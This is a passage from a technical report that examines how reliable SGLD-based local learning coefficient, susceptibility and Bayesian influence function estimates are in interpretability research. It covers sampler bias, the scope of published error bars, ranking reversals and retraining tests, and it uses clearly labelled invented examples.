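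The Metropolis draws also stayed close to the localizing Gaussian, but their average loss still measured curvature, which qualifies the objection that strongly localized SGLD "leaves only the prior". Measuring more than the trace requires a higher nβ as well as strong localization.

### A spectrum without a gap

To see what happens at higher nβ, Ji and colleagues estimated the Fisher spectrum of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They used a Lanczos method, which approximates the distribution of eigenvalues by multiplying the matrix by random vectors. The quadratic formula then gives the estimate for any nβ and γ. The table shows the median estimate at the final checkpoint as a fraction of the value predicted from the trace alone.

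| nβ/γ | 10² | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the trace prediction | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The estimate kept growing as nβ/γ increased, with no plateau at which to read off λ. The last two tenfold increases in the table each multiplied the estimate by about four, and the next two, up to 10⁸, multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4 as the very flat directions began to contribute. If the spectrum had a clear gap, the estimate would have stopped growing once nβ/γ passed it. The deep linear benchmarks could not have revealed this problem because their curvatures are well separated.

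Sampling in this range was also difficult. They used a full-gradient Metropolis sampler to study seven components at six checkpoints, with inverse temperatures up to a million. They sampled both the true loss and its quadratic approximation, and both passed the R-hat and ESS thresholds in only 405 of 630 cases. The failures were concentrated at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, and in MLPs at the widest spread. At those high inverse temperatures, steep directions force short steps, so the other directions take a long time to explore.

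Inside the region, the loss was close to quadratic. Its average differed from the quadratic approximation by a median of 0.04% at a spread of 2.5% of typical weight size, and by 2.5% at a spread of 20%. At nβ/γ = 10⁴, correcting for higher-order terms changed the estimate by a median of 0.03%. In this model, the Hessian's full spectrum, though not its trace alone, explained nearly everything that a local estimate measures, even though the usual argument for the LLC is that it detects degeneracy the Hessian misses. The result doesn't determine λ itself, which depends on directions too flat to detect at any of these temperatures.

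### Geometry and causal role during training

The Fisher trace changed with the components' causal importance, but mostly because both followed a trend across the whole model. After controlling for starting loss, weight size and training step, the median correlation between changes in a component's trace and changes in its ablation effect was 0.51. Replacing the component's own ablation curve with the median curve of all components gave 0.50. The estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁶ was more specific to individual components, with a correlation of 0.40 for a component's own curve and 0.13 for the median curve. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own curves was only 0.09.

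Single-component estimates also miss redundancy. The eight first-layer heads can partly replace one another, so removing all of them can do far more damage than their individual effects suggest. Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in their summed individual effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together. A separate measure of how pairs of components interact weakly tracked the extra effect of removing both, with a median correlation of about 0.15 for circuit pairs and 0.05 for control pairs.

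### How far the audit generalizes

The study covers one model and one artificial task, and the SGLD audit covers only 24 conditions with short chains. The audit used plain SGLD, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland found RMSProp preconditioning more effective. Preconditioning could help the chains settle, but if it leaves the target distribution unchanged, γ = 100 still allows samples to spread by 0.1 along flat directions.

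Ji and colleagues call their settings with γ = 100 standard, but practice varies. The introductory example for *DevInterp* uses a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30 and 200 draws, and its documentation warns that all sampling is sensitive to such choices. Because γ and the step size can change an estimate by orders of magnitude, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends keeping them constant in comparisons. The Pythia results show that this isn't always enough, because the same noise has a larger effect on a checkpoint with smaller weights. As of early December 2026, Timaeus does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit.

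Two other studies offer more favourable evidence from large models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compared LLC estimates for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with how far the models could be compressed, and found a close and sometimes linear relationship. This supports using the estimates as a relative measure. But compression methods such as rounding perturb the weights, as the sampling does, so one would expect a relationship even if the chains had moved far from w* and the estimates were poor approximations of λ.

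Wang and colleagues tested susceptibilities by using SGLD covariances to reweight the training data of their 9-billion-parameter reward model, then retraining it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the benchmark questions where length and formatting favour the wrong answer. It fell by 14.0 points where they favour the right answer, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same data weights also reduced the bias towards length and formatting in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it tests a prediction about what retraining will do. But the reweighting only needs to push a few average losses in the right direction, so it could succeed even if the individual covariances had large errors.

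## What the error bars in interpretability papers contain

In the reward-model study, accuracy on the hard benchmark questions rose by 14.2 points, with an error bar of 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues calculated the error bar by retraining the model with five random seeds and comparing each run with an unweighted run from the same seed. All five runs used the same data weights, which came from one set of SGLD chains. The error bar therefore shows how much the gain varies between training seeds and doesn't include error from SGLD sampling. Error bars in other papers show the spread between chains, or between repeats of a whole experiment, but look the same when plotted.

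### Sampler settings in published work

Hoogland and colleagues found training stages in small regression transformers using LLC curves estimated from 10 chains per checkpoint, each with 4,000 steps after burn-in. Covariances need more draws than averages, but several later studies of covariances used only four chains of a few hundred draws each.

Two of those studies have not come up earlier in this report. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) chose training data to encourage or suppress particular internal structures, first in a language model with 3 million parameters and then in small transformers that classify strings of brackets. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer to generate grids with a connected path from bottom to top (percolation) and another to simulate colliding particles.

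| Analysis | Model | Chains | Draws per chain | Steps to relax a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIF, image examples | Inception-v1 | 15 | 1,000 | 20 |
| BIF, text examples | Pythia-2.8B | 5 | 1,000 | 360 |
| BIF, image retraining test | ResNet-9, 2 million parameters | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| BIF, text retraining test | Pythia-14M | 4 | 300 | 20 |
| Patterning, language | 3 million parameters | 4 | 300 | 22 |
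| Patterning, brackets | Small transformers | 4 | 5,000 | 1,300 |
| Reward model | 9 billion parameters | 4 | 100 | About 40 |
| Percolation | 15 million parameters | 12 | 512 | At least 40,000 |
| Colliding particles | 433,000 parameters | 16 | 200 | At least 2,000 |

The last column gives 2/(εγ), the relaxation time along a direction where only the pull toward w* acts. It assumes plain SGLD, except in the last three rows, where an RMSProp preconditioner can lengthen the steps by up to a factor of 1/κ.

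The percolation chains ran for 10,240 steps and kept the last 512. Even if the preconditioner lengthened every step by its maximum factor of 1,000, the variance along a flat direction would reach only 40% of its equilibrium value by the end. All 12 chains would have the same shortfall, so the spread between them would not reveal it. The particle chains ran for 2,000 steps, and their variance along a flat direction could reach at most 86% of its equilibrium value.

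The reward-model chains have the opposite problem, because in most directions they probably sampled little more than the localizing Gaussian. With γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300, the loss constrains a direction more than the Gaussian does only if the curvature there is above about 167. The chains took 30 steps between draws, or 3,000 steps in all, and should settle quickly because γ was so large. If γ alone constrained the draws, each weight would vary by about 0.0045, compared with 0.1 in the Pythia-1B audit, so the audit's finding that samples had moved far from the trained network doesn't carry over directly.

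The covariances from strongly localized runs can still be informative. Kreer and colleagues show that, near a minimum, the leading term of a BIF is the classical influence function with γ added to the Hessian. When γ is much larger than the Hessian term, this reduces to the inner product of two gradients divided by γ. Computing that inner product requires no sampling, so checking the SGLD covariances against it would take little compute. Some of any difference would come from a second-order term involving the Hessians of the two losses.

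Researchers chose the step sizes in different ways. Hitchcock and colleagues swept ε, nβ and γ and inspected plots of the loss. They rejected settings where the loss spiked, failed to level off or was strongly autocorrelated, and settings where independent chains levelled off at different values. These are sensible checks, but the last one favours settings with small differences between chains, which are what the published error bars measure. Wang and Murfet chose small steps for the bracket models because larger ones often made the chains unstable. They also picked 30 of 270 existing models to study, partly because SGLD was reasonably stable on them. For Pythia-14M, Kreer and colleagues searched widely and reported the best score they found.

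### What varies behind each bar

The table shows which of the four gaps each published interval covers.

| Interval | λ_ideal versus λ | Sampler bias | Finite-run error | Data and training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-data susceptibilities, standard error across chains | No | No | Random part | No |
| BIF image retraining scores, standard error over five full repeats | No | No | Random part | Training seeds |
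| Reward-model accuracy, standard error over five retraining seeds | No | No | No | Retraining seeds |
| Bracket classifiers, spread over 100 retrained models | No | No | No | Seeds and data order |
| ResNet18 LLCs, spread over five seeds | No | No | Random part | Training seeds |

Susceptibilities and BIFs have no single limiting value, so for them the first column refers to the choice of nβ and γ. No row covers either that choice or sampler bias.

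The error bars for the physical data cover random error better than most. Each chain had its own minibatches, injected noise and data for evaluating the losses, so errors from any of these sources appear as differences between chains.

The number of repeats also matters. With five seeds, one standard error on either side gives only about a 63% interval, and a 95% interval needs 2.78 standard errors. The 95% interval for the reward model's 14.2-point gain is therefore about 10.9 to 17.5 points. Its loss on RewardBench 2, a second benchmark, is 1.4 ± 0.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.5. Both effects are distinguishable from retraining noise, but the second could be anything from negligible to nearly twice the reported size.

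Some error bars are hard to interpret. For Pythia-14M, Kreer and colleagues tested how well three methods predict the losses of 100 retrained models. The BIF scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC, an approximation to the classical influence function. The standard deviations are 0.112 and 0.125, but it's unclear from the table's caption what variation they describe. If it is variation among the 100 retrained models, the standard errors are about 0.01 and EK-FAC is clearly better, but if it is variation between repeats of the whole experiment, the difference could be chance.

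The researchers acknowledge doubts about sampling quality in the text, but none of their error bars include this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues write that the relationship between their samples and the intended posterior is "not under good theoretical control". Kreer and colleagues name the quality of posterior sampling as the BIF's main limitation, and attribute the weak Pythia-14M result to "the current immaturity of SGLD sampling practice". Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how their results depend on sampler settings, and rely instead on the correct predictions their susceptibilities made.

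### Absolute values and signs

Claims about the size of an LLC are the most vulnerable to error because all four gaps affect them. Changing the localization strength alone can change an estimate tenfold, so an interval such as 959 ± 2 can be accurate for one sampler setting but useless as an estimate of λ. Few interpretability results depend on the exact number, but comparisons with d/2 and comparisons between papers that used different settings do.

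A claim about the sign of a susceptibility is also absolute, because the sign depends on where zero is. Multiplying every covariance by the same positive factor leaves the signs unchanged, but adding a constant can reverse them. In the particle simulator, the susceptibility of the attention heads to collisions changed from positive to negative during training, at about the time the model learned to predict collisions. Hitchcock and colleagues take this to mean that the heads were at first poorly suited to states with many collisions and became well suited to them.

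If the sampling chains have not settled, the overall loss and the extra loss on states with many collisions could drift together, which would make the susceptibility too negative by a constant amount. This might shift when the curve crosses zero, but it is less likely to create the whole pattern, because the change coincided with a rapid fall in the prediction error on colliding particles, which was measured separately.

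Baker and colleagues subtract each attention head's average before interpreting the signs, which removes any error that shifts all of a head's values equally. A negative value then supports only the weaker, safer claim that a head responds more negatively to one token than to the average token.

### Rankings and the argument that bias cancels

A common defence of imperfect estimates is that bias matters less in comparisons. If b_A and b_B are the biases of the estimates for two networks, then

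estimate_B − estimate_A = (λ_B − λ_A) + (b_B − b_A).

The bias cancels exactly if b_A and b_B are equal. If both estimates are off by the same factor, their ratio and order are still correct. Using the same sampler settings for both networks does not guarantee either condition, because the bias also depends on the networks' curvatures and gradient noise.

The next table describes two invented networks with quadratic losses. The estimates are what a perfect sampler would return at nβ = 1,000, so they contain no sampler bias or random error.

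| Network | λ | Estimate at γ = 1 | Estimate at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200 directions of curvature 1 | 100 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| B: 100 directions of curvature 1 and 400 of curvature 0.01 | 250 | 231.8 | 63.6 |

At γ = 1, both estimates are slightly low and the order is correct. At γ = 100, the estimate for B falls by three quarters while the estimate for A falls by a tenth, and the order reverses. Settled chains would agree closely on the wrong order. Someone who wants λ_ideal at γ = 100 rather than λ would call these numbers correct, but would have to add "at this setting" when describing A as the more complex network.

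Estimation errors are more likely to cancel when the objects compared are alike. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, for instance, use refined LLCs to compare attention heads within one small transformer. The heads have the same number of weights and process the same data, although their weight sizes and gradient noise can differ. Urdshals and colleagues study compressibility across Pythia models of different sizes. If every LLC estimate in that study were off by the same factor, the relationship between LLC and compressibility would keep its shape, but an error that grew or shrank with model size would change it.

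The linear benchmarks and the Pythia-1B audit both gave some evidence that rankings are preserved even when the absolute values are wrong. In the audit, however, the ranking's agreement with causal importance depended on the units chosen for the weights.

Random variation can also cancel when two methods are compared, which makes their separate error bars too wide for judging the difference. In the image retraining test, Kreer and colleagues found that scores varied substantially between seeds, but the BIF, EK-FAC and a simpler method based on gradient similarity gave consistent scores within each seed. Since much of the variation was shared, the standard error of the within-seed differences would be better than the overlap of two error bars for judging which method predicts best. The same cancellation would hide any problem common to all the methods. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either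 the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

Researchers can test whether the errors in two estimates cancel by applying the earlier checks on step size and run length, and a change of γ, to the difference between the estimates. In the table above, raising γ from 1 to 100 lowers both estimates, but by different amounts, so the difference between them changes from +132 to −27.

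### Changes during training

An LLC curve compares checkpoints of one network, so the architecture and data are the same. This helps, but the bias can still change during training. Hitchcock and colleagues looked for a single sampler setting that gave healthy loss plots at every checkpoint they wanted to analyse. Using one setting prevents spurious trends caused by changes in the settings, but it doesn't keep the bias constant.

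Even where sampler bias can't explain a change in the LLC, a curve from one training run shows only what happened in that run. Chain error bars don't show whether another seed would produce the same stages at the same times.

A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 trained toy models from 20 seeds, and only about a quarter of the runs had a clean transition. The LLC estimates drifted more in the runs without a transition than in those with one. Someone who had trained only one model and seen its LLC estimate change could therefore have inferred a transition that didn't happen.

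The study is too small to show how common this is. Five clean transitions out of 20 give a 95% interval of about 9% to 49% for the underlying rate. Toy models may also behave differently from language models, where Hoogland and colleagues could compare LLC plateaus with independently measured changes in behaviour. A larger drift could come from real changes in geometry, changes in sampler bias or both. Still, the result suggests that researchers need several seeds and a second measure of the transition to support a claim about training stages.

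### Clusters and principal components

Baker and colleagues look for patterns in a large table of susceptibilities, an approach they call structural inference. The rows are tokens in context, the columns are attention heads, and the entries are covariances estimated from SGLD draws. They then use principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. Chain standard errors on individual entries don't measure how stable these combinations are.

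In their two-layer language model, the first component accounted for 95.34% of the variance among the eight heads of the first layer and 99.14% among the eight heads of the second. The second component accounted for 1.83% and 0.39%. Researchers use later versions of this second component to identify the induction circuit (heads that continue repeated sequences).

A component that explains only 0.39% of the variance can still be more than noise, because the percentages limit how much noise there can be. Suppose all the heads in the second layer responded identically, apart from independent errors equal to 1% of each head's variance. The first component would then account for 99.1% of the variance, and each of the other seven for about 0.125%. The measured second component is three times that size, while the third, at 0.11%, is about what noise would produce.

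This calculation has two weaknesses. First, errors that all the heads share, for example from using the same minibatches, would go into the first component. Second, errors in different tokens are correlated because they come from the same draws, and this correlation can make the noise components uneven. With few effective draws, the largest could be well above the average.

Replication is more convincing. Wang and Murfet report that the second component consistently separates the heads of the induction circuit from the others across random seeds. They also give the component's share of the variance over all 16 heads for several retrained models, where the label is the weight given to the loss on tokens in repeated sequences:

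| Model | Share of second component |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.24% |
| Retrained, weight 1 | 2.96% |
| Retrained, weight 0 | 0.98% |
| Retrained, weight 2 | 2.88% |
| Retrained, weight 4 | 2.16% |

Each retrained row comes from one seed. The first two models both trained with unmodified weights, although the second repeated a smaller amount of data several times, and their shares differ by 0.72 points. The drop to 0.98% at weight 0 is larger than that difference and agrees with a separate measurement showing that the circuit hardly formed. The other retrained models differ by no more than about 0.8 points, so one seed each isn't enough to interpret the differences. The share at weight 4 is the lowest of these three, although the circuit formed earlier and more strongly in models trained with that weight.

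Clusters have another problem, because a clustering algorithm usually returns groups even when the data contain none. According to Wang and Murfet, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, and half of these clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into a large set of simpler features and uses no SGLD, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a match. The other half could come from structure that the autoencoder missed, differences between the two models, or sampling artefacts.

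### Predictions tested by retraining

Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens according to the second principal component and trained four models at each weight. Setting the weight of the selected tokens to zero almost entirely prevented the induction circuit from forming. Raising it to four made the circuit form earlier, often with three induction heads instead of one or two. A component that was only noise would be very unlikely to produce this result.

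Their bracket experiment shows how an intervention can succeed for a reason other than the intended one. The models learned to separate valid strings of brackets from invalid ones, and two rules fit the training data perfectly. The Nested rule requires the brackets to match properly, while the Equal-Count rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Test strings with equal counts but wrong nesting show which rule a model has learned. On the original data, the average accuracy on these strings was 0.310, so most models had learned Equal-Count.

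Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that should raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They then built two new datasets and trained 100 models on each.

| Dataset | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
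| Almost Equal | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

The first dataset worked as designed. The second moved the models in the desired direction, but the measured LLCs fell, although the design required one of them to rise. A researcher who had measured only the final accuracy would have concluded that both datasets worked as designed. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction. Errors in the susceptibilities or the LLC estimates could also explain the mismatch, and the retraining result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

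The prediction in the percolation experiment may not have needed a sampler. Each grid site is occupied with probability h, and only grids that contain a connected path count. Susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn more about connected paths from grids with smaller h, and models trained on more of those grids did learn faster. But Hitchcock and colleagues computed the inner product of two loss gradients, which requires no SGLD, and it also ranked the values of h consistently throughout training. They consider it a less clean predictor because it changed sign twice while the model was learning and separated the values less clearly. The success of the prediction is still only weak evidence that the covariances are accurate if a much simpler quantity contains similar information.

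The Pythia-14M retraining test allows a similar comparison, but the result is less favourable. Gradient similarity scored 0.198, well above the BIF's 0.110. With γ = 50,000 and nβ = 800, the BIF should be close to gradient similarity except in directions with curvature above about 60. The BIF runs varied only the attention weights and scaled the covariances to correlations, so the two scores need not match exactly. But sampling noise is a plausible cause of the gap. If the runs used plain SGLD and recorded every step, the 1,200 draws would estimate a covariance along flat directions only about as well as 60 independent draws, and two unrelated losses would typically have an estimated correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative.

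In the reward-model experiment, the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond answer length. The data weights tended to be lower for training pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, with a correlation of −0.23. But when Wang and colleagues tried weights based only on length, those weights overshot the target and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 far more than the original weights did.

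They also traced a side effect to particular training examples. Accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming fell by 44.1 points in the easy version of the benchmark. The weights had sharply reduced the influence of 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop to 13.3 points. This confirms a claim about a group's average weight, which is more specific than a claim about overall accuracy.

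The main intervention, which used 74,508 training pairs to change three average losses, could work even if individual susceptibilities had large errors. Suppose it changed only one average loss, and each weight had an independent error as large as the real variation between weights. Over all the pairs, these errors would nearly cancel, changing the first-order effect by only about 0.4%. The actual errors come from the same 400 draws, so they are correlated and cancel less well. Wang and colleagues also tuned the overall strength of the reweighting, which can compensate for covariances that are all too small or too large.

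The weights would have a mean of 1 if the averages over the dataset were exact, but their actual mean was 0.97 for the three-loss target and 0.82 for a more detailed target with 15 losses. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to estimating the training loss from minibatches. They normalized the weights to correct for this, but normalization restores only the average and doesn't fix errors that differ between pairs.

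More detailed predictions were less accurate. The 15-loss target set a separate goal for each subject, with the largest for computer code. Accuracy on hard code questions rose by only 2.1 ± 2.2 points, while accuracy on hard mathematics questions rose by 22.7 ± 3.9, even though the mathematics goal was half as large. The goals were for losses, so changes in accuracy need not match them exactly, and the changes were too large for a first-order theory to be reliable. Still, the result supports the general direction of the intervention more than its quantitative details.

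When Wang and colleagues reused the weights on other models, hard-question accuracy rose by 16.0 ± 1.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and by 13.6 ± 0.8 points in the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 ± 1.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. SGLD never sampled these models, so the gains suggest that the weights capture something about the training data. The gains are weaker evidence that the weights describe the geometry around one set of trained parameters.

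### An error budget with invented numbers

This example shows how much an error bar can grow when it includes more than the variation between chains. The numbers are invented but realistic in size. A researcher measures the LLC of a small language model at two checkpoints and claims that it rises by 60 during a stage of training. Four chains, each run at both checkpoints with the same random numbers, give increases with a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is therefore 4, and the researcher reports a rise of 60 ± 4.

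The researcher then repeats the measurement with half the step size and twice the steps.

| Setting | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original step size | 310 | 370 | 60 |
| Half the step size, twice the steps | 300 | 350 | 50 |
| Extrapolated to zero step size | 290 | 330 | 40 |

A third of the reported rise was step-size bias. The bias was 20 at the first checkpoint and 40 at the second, so it didn't cancel. If the second set of runs also has a standard error of 4, the extrapolated rise has a standard error of √(4 × 16 + 16), or about 9.

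Next, the researcher repeats the estimates with several different samples of text, and the rise varies with a standard deviation of 6. For this one network, the estimated rise is now 40 with a standard error of √(80 + 36), or about 11, so the LLC probably rose, but by an uncertain amount.

To support a claim about the training method, the researcher trains more networks, five in total, each with its own seed and text sample, and measures the rise in each at the original step size. The average is 56 and the standard deviation is 26, so the standard error of the average is about 12. The chain and data errors already contribute to the differences between the five networks, so adding them again would count them twice.

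The step-size correction of −20 comes from only one network and has a standard error of about 11. If it applies to all five networks, the average rise is 36, with a standard error of about 16 and a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 72.

| Claim | Estimate | Standard error | Sources of error included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rise | 60 | 4 | Chains |
| Rise in this network | 40 | 11 | Chains, step size, text sample |
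| Average rise for this training method | 36 | 16 | Chains, step size, text sample, training seed |

The effect of changing the localization strength γ doesn't belong in this sum, because different values of γ define different quantities. If doubling γ lowers the rise from 60 to 48, more runs wouldn't average out the difference of 12, so the researcher should report both results. The researcher should also do a run with twice as many steps at the original step size to check that the chains have settled, which all the calculations above assume.

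The budget also shows that more computation would help more if used to measure the step-size correction than to run extra chains. Running infinitely many chains on each of the five networks would lower the standard error of the five-network average only from 11.6 to 11.5. Measuring the correction on all five networks instead of one would cut the correction's standard error from about 11 to 5 if the correction is similar in each network, and would also test whether it is similar.
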